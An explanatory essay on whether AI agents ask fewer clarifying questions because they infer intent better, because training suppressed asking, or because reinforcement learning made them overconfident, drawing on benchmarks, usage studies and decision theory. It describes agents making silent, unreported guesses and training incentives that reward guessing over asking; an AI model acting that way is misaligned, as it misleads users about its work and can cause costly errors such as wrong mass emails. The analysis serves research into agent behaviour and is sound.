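# Do AI agents ask fewer questions because they infer intent better?

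## Do AI agents ask fewer questions, and what could explain it?

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that uses tools to open files, run code, query databases and send messages. People give it tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. Suppose someone at a software company types, "email the customers who were active last quarter". "Active" might mean customers who logged in or customers who paid, and "last quarter" might follow the calendar or the company's financial year. The resulting lists could differ by thousands of names. This is an *underspecified request*, meaning that it leaves out something the result depends on.

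An agent asks a *clarifying question* to learn what the user meant, for example whether a customer who logged in but bought nothing counts as active. A request for permission, such as "The list has 4,200 names, shall I send it?", is different because the agent may have no doubt about what the user meant.

The agent can also choose an interpretation and proceed. If it finds that the sales team's dashboard counts a customer as active after one paid order in ninety days, and uses that definition, it makes a *grounded assumption*, a choice supported by evidence available to it. If it checks nothing, takes "active" to mean "logged in" and sends the emails, it makes a *silent guess*, a choice without adequate evidence that it never tells the user about. If it reports its choice as it proceeds ("I counted customers with a paid order"), it makes a *stated assumption*, which may or may not have good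 evidence behind it. Stating the assumption lets the user catch a mistake, although with an email the note is of little use unless it arrives before the email is sent.

An assumption can be right without being grounded. If half of all users mean "logged in" and half mean "paid", an agent that picks blindly will be right half the time. A grounded assumption can also be wrong, for example because the dashboard is two years out of date. So one correct result is poor evidence that an agent understood the request. Over many requests, though, grounded assumptions should be right far more often than blind picks.

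It also matters whether the agent could have found the answer without asking. A *recoverable gap* is missing information that the agent could infer or look up from the request, the files, the history or its tools. A gap is *unrecoverable* if only the user can fill it, for example when the user has a private view of what "active" means and nobody wrote it down. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), which advises users of the company's coding agent, says that when the agent meets something unknown it has to go on its "best guess of what I want", and that bigger jobs contain more unknowns. That phrase covers both grounded assumptions and silent guesses.

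A wrong choice can waste a lot of work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends thirty actions on a quarterly report before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters. One question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work.

### Why training might discourage questions

Developers train agents partly by *agentic reinforcement learning*, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with tools and earns a reward for the outcome. The model attempts each task many times, and an automatic check, such as software tests or comparison with a stored answer, marks each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the reward signal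 is binary (correct or incorrect).

An underspecified task in this setup might have two equally likely readings, with a checker that accepts only one and no user to answer questions. An agent that guesses earns the reward in half its attempts. An agent that asks gets no reply, and if the question ends the attempt, it earns nothing. Even with ten equally likely readings, guessing would earn the reward a tenth of the time, which is still more than asking would earn. Training of this kind would push the model towards guessing however uncertain it was. The habit might then carry over to real use, where a user could have answered in seconds.

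This argument from incentives depends on there being no user during training. A developer can add a *simulated user*, usually a second language model that holds the hidden intent and answers the agent's questions, and then asking can raise the expected reward. Deng and colleagues recommend their own test, which includes such a user, for training as well as evaluation. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. How much the incentive against asking still affects finished models is an empirical question.

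An agent might ask few questions for two reasons. The *better-inference explanation* is that agents ask less because they resolve more gaps correctly from context. The *suppressed-asking explanation* is that training made them less willing to ask at the same level of uncertainty. Both could be true of one model. The explanations differ in what happens when the agent doesn't ask. If better inference is the cause, the person who wanted the emails sent gets the right list without being interrupted, but if suppressed asking is the cause, the list may be wrong.

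OpenAI makes the case for better inference in *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for its flagship model. The company writes that Astra fills "routine gaps" from context and "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can ask a question and keep working on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it proceeds on assumptions where appropriate and waits on consequential decisions. OpenAI gives examples, but none of the announcement's benchmark tables shows how often Astra asks or what share of its assumptions turned out right. OpenAI is describing its own product, and it doesn't quite claim that Astra asks less, only that it chooses its questions better.

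### Whether agents ask less than they did

It is uncertain whether AI agents now ask fewer questions. An agent's *ask rate* is the share of tasks in which it asks a clarifying question, though some sources count turns instead of tasks. A good test would compare the ask rates of one developer's successive models on the same underspecified tasks, with the same tools and instructions. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

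The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, its coding agent. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Human interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly. Anthropic presents the rates in a chart, and *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and humans interrupted in 7.1%.

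That doesn't fit well with the simplest version of suppressed asking, in which agents have stopped asking altogether. But the chart compares easy tasks with hard ones over the same few months, so it doesn't show a trend, and hard tasks presumably contain more gaps. Anthropic reads the pattern as a sign of "some calibration" but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments, that some of its questions may be unnecessary, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything, may affect the count.

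The count also seems to include more than clarifying questions. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons it stopped work, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, which is sometimes a question about intent and sometimes a technical consultation. Requests for credentials made up 12% and requests for approval 11%. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions must have followed a bad assumption, but the categories are too coarse to show what share did.

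Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate, as graded by Claude, doubled on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes are consistent with better inference of intent. But they don't show that the agent asked fewer questions, because interventions are actions by the human and can become rarer whatever happens to the number of questions.

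The longest turns in Claude Code also got longer. A turn lasts until the agent finishes or asks something, or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across model releases, whereas a pure capability effect should produce a jump at each launch. A change in training that suppressed questions would also arrive with a new model, so the smooth rise is evidence against that explanation too. It suggests instead that users were handing over bigger jobs or trusting the tool more, or that the product around the model was improving.

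For chat assistants, as opposed to agents, there is a comparison across generations, and it suggests that newer models ask more questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 single messages that each lacked a crucial fact. Another model marked every reply out of ten, taking off four points if the questions missed the most critical unknown. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, which amounts to almost never asking. The newest at the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 67%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the message, even a word limit. These are rubric marks, so they can't be read directly as ask rates. A one-message chat also has no files to search, so even a model that is better at inferring intent has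 little to infer it from.

A smaller comparison, from the dialogue task of *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), had a similar result. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 8B asked 354 and Llama 3.3 70B asked 383. Just prompting Llama 2 to reason step by step raised its count to 303 or 327, depending on the prompt. The models also differ in size, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The small Llama 3.2 3B, a much later model than Llama 2, asked only 278. The totals also include irrelevant questions. Still, neither result fits the idea that newer models in general ask less.

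Deng and colleagues come closest to tracking agents' question-asking over time. They wrote 210 search questions that fit both an obscure target and a better-known lookalike, and gave a simulated user the details that tell the two apart. Over fifteen months of model releases, accuracy stayed at roughly 6% to 14%, while accuracy on BrowseComp, a search test with complete questions, rose seven-fold. So agents became much better at searching but hardly better at handling ambiguity that search cannot resolve. However, the study tracked correct answers over time, so agents could have asked more questions, fewer, or the same number of worse ones.

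### Why ask rates alone favour neither explanation

Current agents differ enormously in how much they ask, and this difference is well documented. Gulati and colleagues ran three models for 100 sessions each on underspecified office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a company with its websites, files and databases. The agents had a tool for asking the user, and a simulated user answered with exactly the information missing from the request. Nothing prompted the agents to ask at any particular moment.

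| Model | Ask rate | Questions in total | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – |

An agent's ask rate can fall because the agent is uncertain less often or because it needs to be more uncertain before it asks. Gemini 3 Flash, which asked 0% of the time, may have found the missing details in the company's files or made them up. The ask rates therefore don't show that it is reckless or that GPT-5.2 is careful.

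Two agents could each receive 100 underspecified requests and ask for clarification on 20 of them. If the first has read the files and gets 76 of the remaining 80 right, while the second has read nothing and gets 40 right, their ask rates are still identical. Only scoring the requests they didn't ask about would show the difference.

There is also no correct ask rate to compare the three models with. Gulati and colleagues used tasks where the missing information makes the agent fail, tasks where it leads to a valid but unintended result, and tasks where the agent succeeds without it. An agent that asked in every session would therefore have asked unnecessarily in some of them.

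Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, even though GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often and its questions were generally more specific. For example, GPT-5.2 asked whether to use first-quarter data for the fiscal or the calendar year, which a user would want it to check. Gulati and colleagues hypothesize that the quality of questions may matter more than their number. However, these success rates don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred intent better, because the tasks are hard for other reasons. In the main experiment on the same benchmark, even agents that received the complete instructions succeeded at most 29% of the time, counting the best of three tries. A failed session is therefore weak evidence that the agent made a wrong assumption.

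The ranking of models changes from one test to the next. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) had models follow building instructions from two simulated partners, one who leaves things implicit and one who speaks literally. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions in the entire session. Gemini and Claude models did ask, nearly always on the underspecified trials, where asking was appropriate. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the contrast with the office tasks. Otherwise, OpenAI's models went from almost never asking to asking in half of all sessions within one version number, and Google's went from asking sensibly to never asking. A trend pieced together from ask rates in separate studies would therefore mostly reflect differences between the studies.

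### Other reasons for fewer questions

Several things can lower an agent's ask rate without changing how well the model infers intent or how willing it is to ask. The most direct is the instructions it gets from the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes a sample prompt that tells the agent the user "cannot answer questions mid-task". The agent is told to take reversible actions without asking and to stop only when the work is complete or when it needs input that only the user can give. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has one sample for a bolder agent, which infers the most likely useful action when intent is unclear, and one for a more hesitant agent, which sticks to research and recommendations. Neither tells the agent to ask. Instructions also change between model generations. Anthropic's *The new rules of context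 engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, so a before-and-after comparison of the product would vary both the model and its instructions.

Sometimes the agent has no way to ask. Deng and colleagues note that most search agents cannot consult the user during a search, and that commercial ones ask for clarification only once, at the start.

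Requests may also be getting clearer, or at least clearer requests may need less discussion. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated users' expertise partly on how precisely they worded their instructions. An expert's prompt led to about twelve agent actions, compared with about five for a novice's. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. When users decide what they want and say so in the first message, the agent has much less to ask about.

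Some users would rather not be asked. Sturgeon and colleagues observe that experienced users may knowingly send an ambiguous message because they prefer a useful answer based on assumptions to a delay. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. These approvals are about permission to act, not about clarifying what the user meant. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to prefer letting the agent run and correcting it when it goes wrong.

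## How would better inference and suppressed asking each change when an agent asks?

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much trouble asking would cause. Combining these three quantities in a rule lets us specify exactly what better inference and suppressed asking would each change.

### When a question is worth asking

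Suppose an agent has a leading reading of a request, meaning the one it considers most likely, and that this reading is right with probability *p*. If the agent goes ahead on a wrong reading, the user loses *L*, for example the time it takes to redo the work. A question costs the user *c*, mostly in interruption and delay. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *c* for certain and nothing after that, because the agent then knows the right reading. So the agent should ask when

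(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

With *L* = 10 and *c* = 2, the agent should ask when *p* is below 0.8. If it is 60% sure, acting has an expected loss of 4, which is more than *c*, so it should ask. If it is 90% sure, the expected loss is 1, so it should act. Raising *L* to 100 moves the threshold to 0.98, so an agent about to email thousands of customers should ask in cases where an agent writing a draft shouldn't.

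The rule assumes that the user knows the answer and that one question is enough to get it. But users sometimes reply "whatever you think is best". If one answer in five is like that, a question saves only 0.8 × (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The rule also ignores any value in deferring to a human for its own sake and the option of looking things up. If checking the sales dashboard costs 0.5, the agent should usually check first and ask only if it is still unsure.

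Versions of this rule long predate language models. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and offered to schedule meetings. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.) LookOut used a text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option two utilities, one if the user wanted help and one if not. Each option's expected utility is then a straight line in the probability, and the best option is the one whose line is highest. Typically there are two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. If a right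 action has utility 0, a wrong action −*L*, and a question −*c* whether or not the user wanted help, the upper threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*, as above.

Horvitz points out that the thresholds change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the program can be less sure. Users of LookOut could also set the thresholds. A change in either the probability estimate or the thresholds could therefore reduce the number of questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also separates the estimate from the threshold. Its prompt requires the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and to ask whenever the rating reaches a set threshold.

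Better inference reduces questions by raising *p* on requests that used to be unclear. Suppressed asking leaves *p* unchanged and lowers the threshold for acting without asking, as if questions had become more disruptive or mistakes less harmful.

### The value of information

The rule is a special case of a more general idea from decision theory, the *value of information*. This is the difference between how well the agent can expect to do after hearing the answer and how well it can expect to do now:

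value of a question = E[best expected utility after the answer] − best expected utility now.

The E is an average over the answers the user might give, and an agent should ask when the value of asking exceeds its cost. If the leading reading has probability *p* and any mistake causes a fixed loss *L*, the value is (1 − *p*)*L*. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value before costs is never negative, provided the agent updates its beliefs correctly and has the same actions available after the answer. Intuitively, the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway.

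Asking has no value when no answer would change what the agent does. If the customers who logged in last quarter are exactly the ones who paid, both readings of "active customers" produce the same mailing list. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around such cases. An agent should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and it should clarify if each preference can be met but no single action suits them all. The models could identify situations that required clarification, but they still intervened when an acceptable action already existed. An agent that learned to drop those needless questions would ask less without inferring intent any better, and without leaving anyone worse off.

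A chat assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by covering every reading. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from five film and television versions. Its direct answers outscored the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. An agent that has to email one list of customers can't cover every reading.

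REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, applies the general rule to a language model. The model first lists several things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts candidate questions, simulates the user's answer under each hypothesis and estimates how good its next action would be given that answer. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the effort of reading and answering it.

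In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR had to prepare meals for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it only roughly matched that agent, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. An agent that chooses its questions well can therefore ask few of them and still get good results, at least with simulated users who answer whenever asked.

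Some methods reward a question for reducing uncertainty, regardless of its effect on the task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions whose answers raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. This raised success on customer-service tasks by 3.7% over no clarification and added only 0.3 steps on average. But an answer can be informative and still leave the right action unchanged. In a question-answering test with GPT-5.4-mini, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that methods based on reducing uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for about the same correctness.

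The value of a question also falls if the user can easily correct a mistake. If being able to correct it reduces the user's loss from 10 to 3, the threshold drops from 0.8 to a third, and the agent should nearly always try something first. In the same question-answering test with Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR at its largest word budget asked 5.57 questions per conversation when its first answer was final and 2.58 when the user could correct it. A standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting asked more questions when correction was possible, 4.45 compared with 3.80. An agent can therefore be right to ask fewer questions when a product makes mistakes easy to undo, even if the model's inference hasn't changed.

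### Ten requests, three agents

An invented example shows how much the two explanations can differ even when the ask rate is the same. An agent receives ten underspecified requests. It is *calibrated*, meaning that readings it gives a 60% probability are right 60% of the time. Its leading reading has *p* = 0.6 on five hard requests and *p* = 0.9 on five easy ones. With *L* = 10 and *c* = 2, it asks about the five hard requests and makes assumptions on the five easy ones, with an expected total of 0.5 wrong assumptions.

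Now suppose a new version of the agent is better at inferring intent, so that its chance of being right rises to 0.95 on four of the five hard cases. It asks once and makes nine assumptions, and the expected number of errors is 4 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Under suppressed asking, the probabilities don't change, but the agent asks about only one of the five hard cases. It can then expect 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.1 errors. A question at *p* = 0.6 is worth 4, so an agent that behaved as if each question carried a penalty of about 4 would be nearly indifferent between asking and acting, and might produce a pattern like this.

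| Agent | Questions | Assumptions | Expected errors | Error rate of assumptions | Total cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 15 |
| Better inference | 1 | 9 | 0.7 | 7.8% | 9 |
| Suppressed asking | 1 | 9 | 2.1 | 23.3% | 23 |

Both new versions ask questions on one request in ten, down from five in ten. One leaves the user 6 better off than before, and the other leaves the user 8 worse off.

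The error rate is more informative than the ask rate, but it can also mislead, because it can rise even when inference improves. Suppose inference improves more modestly, and the agent's confidence on the four hard requests rises only to 0.82, just enough for it to go ahead without asking. It then makes 4 × 0.18 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.22 errors on nine assumptions, or 13.6%, compared with 10% for the old version, even though the total cost falls slightly, from 15 to 14.2. The error rate rises because the agent now makes assumptions on requests that the old version would have asked about.

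A fairer comparison uses the same four requests throughout. The old version's leading reading of them was right 60% of the time. Better inference raises that to 95% (or 82%), while suppressed asking leaves it at 60%. This comparison requires knowing what the old version would have guessed on requests where it asked. Ordinary usage data doesn't record those guesses, so a test has to elicit them.

### Can willingness change by itself?

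The suppressed-asking explanation assumes that an agent can become less willing to ask while its ability to recognise unclear requests stays the same. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people report faint signals, has a measure for each. The *criterion* is how much evidence someone needs before they report a signal, and *sensitivity* is how well they tell signal from noise.

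Sensitivity measures how well an agent distinguishes requests that need a question from those that don't. The standard formula takes the z-score of how often the agent asks when it should and subtracts the z-score of how often it asks when it shouldn't. By this formula, an agent that asks on 80% of the requests that need a question and 20% of those that don't has the same sensitivity as one that asks on 50% and about 5%. If half of all requests need a question, the first agent asks on 50 in 100 requests and the second on about 27, although both are equally good at telling which requests are unclear.

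In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion in 44 open models, using yes-or-no questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size. The criterion depended more on the individual model. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, were on opposite sides of the neutral point, one biased against acting and the other toward it.

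They also moved the criterion deliberately by shifting a model's internal activations in the direction associated with answering "yes", then training an unshifted copy of the model to imitate the result. Readiness to act rose in all four trained models, though in one the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them. The shift carried over to six other tests, including QuestBench, in which the model judges whether it has enough information to solve a problem or needs to ask.

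The QuestBench result is weaker evidence than it looks, because answering "yes" there means going ahead, and models trained only to favour the word "yes" shifted at least as far on tests of that kind. Two of the other tests have no yes-or-no answer, and on these the shift was larger than a preference for "yes" could explain in both models that Dong and colleagues checked. One of these tests, When2Call, includes a clarifying question among the possible replies. So training can change a model's readiness to act almost independently of its judgement. But this training was designed to do that, and it was tested on small open models, most of which had been too reluctant to act. The results show that suppressed asking is a possible mechanism, but they are little evidence of whether the usual training of agents produces it.

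### Overconfidence as a third route

An agent can also ask less because it has become overconfident. Suppose the agent in the example gives its leading reading a probability of 0.9 on four of the hard requests, when the true probability is still 0.6. It applies the rule correctly and goes ahead, because 0.9 is above the 0.8 threshold. It asks once and can expect 2.1 errors in nine assumptions, the same as under suppressed asking. The cause is different, because this agent is willing to ask when it is unsure but overestimates its chance of being right.

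The remedy depends on why the agent asks too little. An agent with suppressed asking still distinguishes the 0.6 requests from the 0.9 ones, so an instruction that restored the right threshold for asking would bring back the four useful questions it had dropped. The overconfident agent gives the four misjudged requests the same 0.9 as the five easy ones. It values a question about any of them at 1, so telling it to ask more would have no effect until its threshold fell below 1, and then it would ask about all nine, including the five easy ones.

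There is evidence that reinforcement learning can make models overconfident, although it comes from tasks other than inferring a user's intent. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. On competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one successful attempt and gains nothing by spreading probability across several.

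The same logic applies to an ambiguous request. If 60% of users mean one thing and 40% mean another, a model that can only guess earns the most reward by always choosing the first reading. Measuring its confidence by how consistently it chooses would then give 100%, even though that reading is right only 60% of the time.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always make models overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as the results of biological experiments. This is closer to inferring intent, because users can mean different things by the same words. Training with the GRPO algorithm made the predictions overconfident, while PPO and RLOO left them well calibrated. Removing one normalisation step from GRPO fixed the overconfidence.

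A developer can also change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration, and that adding a *Brier score* to the reward improved it while accuracy stayed strong. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If a reading is right 60% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.33 for stating 0.9 and 0.24 for stating 0.6, so the model gets a higher reward for stating its confidence accurately.

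Overconfidence and suppressed asking are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, run as a standard reasoning agent, asked very few questions once they set its reasoning effort above "low". If the model had used the extra reasoning to work out what users meant, its answers should have clearly improved as it asked fewer questions. The gains were small and uneven, which counts against better inference in this case. But the experiment didn't measure how sure the model was of its interpretation, so it may have been unwilling to ask or may have become overconfident. The weights were the same at every effort level, so a change in training can't explain the drop.

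### Ambiguity that the model does not see

An agent can be sure of its interpretation of a request because it hasn't considered any other. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model has a reason to ask which film the user means if it has information about both, but not if it has information about only the 2016 one. The paper calls the full set of valid answers *world ambiguity* and the part that a given model has information about and can answer *model ambiguity*.

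To estimate model ambiguity, Tang and colleagues have the model list possible answers and write a more specific question for each. The model then answers each specific question, and an answer counts as valid if the model reliably gives it again. They propose that a model should ask for clarification if it has two or more valid answers, answer if it has one and abstain if it has none. As they acknowledge, this leaves out readings of a question that the model recognises but can't answer. A model that has heard of the 1967 film but doesn't know the cast could still usefully ask which film the user means.

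Larger models found more of the valid answers, but even the strongest missed many. So greater capability can make an agent ask either more or less often. A more capable agent resolves some gaps from context, but it also notices gaps that a weaker one would miss. For example, an agent that takes "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter may become less sure after it opens the finance folder and sees that the company's financial year starts in April. This may partly explain why newer chat models asked more in the test by Sturgeon and colleagues.

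Of the three routes, missing a second reading counts as overconfidence, because the agent puts *p* close to 1 when the true value is lower. In suppressed asking, the agent would notice the second reading and go ahead anyway. Tang and colleagues cite work by Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie with roughly this pattern, in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when a prompt raised the issue but just answered it in ordinary use.

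### What each route predicts

Unrecoverable gaps, which an agent cannot fill from the information it has, distinguish better inference from suppressed asking and overconfidence. Suppose the user has an unstated definition of "active", and everything the agent can see fits two readings equally well. Then *p* is 0.5 for any agent, however capable, and asking has a benefit of 5 and a downside of 2. An agent that has become better at inference should still ask, but suppressed asking or overconfidence can each stop an agent from doing so.

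An agent's stated confidence helps distinguish suppressed asking from overconfidence. An agent that guesses at *p* = 0.6 because it is unwilling to ask should still report confidence near 0.6, while an overconfident one should report something near 0.9. This is a weaker sign, because the training that discourages questions might also teach an agent to sound sure.

The routes can operate together. In the ten-request example, an agent might infer intent more accurately on two of the hard requests (*p* = 0.95), be overconfident about a third, be unwilling to ask about a fourth and ask about the fifth. It would again ask once, and would make 1.4 errors on average in nine assumptions, or 15.6%. The table gives the predictions for each route on its own, with accuracy measured on the requests that an earlier version of the agent would have asked about.

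| Route | Ask rate | Accuracy of assumptions | Asking about unrecoverable gaps | Expressed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better inference | Falls, mainly on recoverable gaps | Rises | Stays about the same | Rises in step with accuracy |
| Suppressed asking | Falls on recoverable and unrecoverable gaps alike | Stays as low as before | Falls | Stays low on the requests where the agent guesses |
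| Overconfidence | Falls wherever the agent overrates its leading reading | Stays as low as before | Falls if the agent overrates its reading there too | Rises without a matching rise in accuracy |

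## Do more capable models infer unstated intent more accurately?

If agents ask fewer questions because they infer intent better, more capable models should more often correctly fill in missing details that can be inferred. Researchers have tested this by leaving requirements out of a request and checking whether the model's work meets them anyway. Stronger models generally meet more of them, and OpenAI claims this kind of improvement for Astra. But the gains are uneven from one version to the next, and a model can meet an unstated requirement without inferring anything about the person who made the request.

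### Requirements left out of a prompt

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the instructions that developers write for products built on language models. They compiled 20 requirements for each of three jobs (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), such as warning travellers about the weather. GPT-4o drafted candidate requirements from published prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of other models' errors. Three annotators then picked the ones they found important. One vote was enough to keep a requirement, so the list may include some that many developers wouldn't care about.

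Each test prompt stated ten of a job's 20 requirements and omitted the rest, and the selection rotated so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. A script or a language model checked the outputs against all 20 requirements. Yang and colleagues counted an omitted requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time. By this standard, the models guessed 41.1% of the omitted requirements. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case.

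The reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, guessed 44.7%. That is about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B, which puts Llama at roughly 37%. Yang and colleagues suggest that o3-mini may use the extra computation to infer requirements. This is plausible, but they tested only three models. O3-mini also differs from Llama in much more than reasoning.

The type of requirement made a bigger difference than the model. Models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as avoiding special characters, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply in certain cases. Yang and colleagues think that format requirements are so universal that developers have trained models to meet them by default. Meeting a conditional requirement is closer to what an agent has to do with an underspecified request, because the model has to pick up on a detail of the particular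 case, such as a trip falling in the rainy season.

The guesses were also unstable. Models' performance on omitted requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as their performance on stated ones. Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of model updates by comparing three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates changed little or helped, but performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. The prompts stayed the same, and so did the evidence of what the developer wanted, so these changes came from the models' default behavior.

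### Common defaults and evidence about the user

A model can infer an unstated requirement correctly because most users want the same thing, or because it has evidence about this particular user. Suppose 90 companies in 100 mean the calendar quarter when they say "last quarter", and the other ten mean their own fiscal quarter. If an agent always assumes the calendar quarter, it will be wrong for those ten, even if their files show which quarter they use. An agent that checks the finance folder first can be right for all 100. The two agents would get the same score on a test that only includes companies that mean the calendar quarter.

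An agent can reasonably rely on a default interpretation if it has good grounds for thinking that 90% of users share it. It should go ahead if the work is easy to redo, but check the files or ask before doing something like emailing thousands of customers.

The test by Yang and colleagues mostly measures how well a model's defaults match what developers commonly want. Apart from the ten stated requirements, the prompts contained nothing about what a particular developer wanted. Models guessed 65.2% of the requirements that came from developers' existing prompts, so developers often write down things the model would have done anyway. This supports the better-inference explanation for routine matters, since an agent has no reason to ask whether a summary should go at the top if nearly everyone wants it there. But it is little evidence that the model would notice when a user doesn't want it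 there.

### Clues the agent can look up

If an agent can find evidence of what the user wants, it doesn't have to fall back on a default. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 scenarios on an iPhone simulated by another language model, which followed a written specification of what each action does. The user's request was short and looked simple, and the agent could discover what it left unstated by exploring the phone. The agent couldn't ask the user questions, so the scores measure what agents do without asking.

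The scenarios cover four categories. In implicit reasoning scenarios, the context changes what the user would want. For example, someone who turns on Do Not Disturb would still need calls from emergency contacts. Catastrophic risk scenarios involve irreversible actions, such as deleting files with no backup. Privacy and security scenarios involve boundaries users take for granted, such as not forwarding internal pricing comments to a new vendor. In accessibility scenarios, the phone contains signs of a need the agent should adapt to, such as impaired vision.

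In one accessibility scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. Connecting them satisfies the literal request, but each person would hear only one stereo channel, and the phone's balance is set far to the right. To pass, the agent has to turn on mono audio, centre the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing, because switching to mono pauses it. In a run that the paper reproduces, the agent reasoned that two people sharing a pair would both need the full sound, read the audio settings and fixed them. It used common knowledge to decide that the settings were worth checking, then read them to find out what to change. These two sources of a correct inference often work together.

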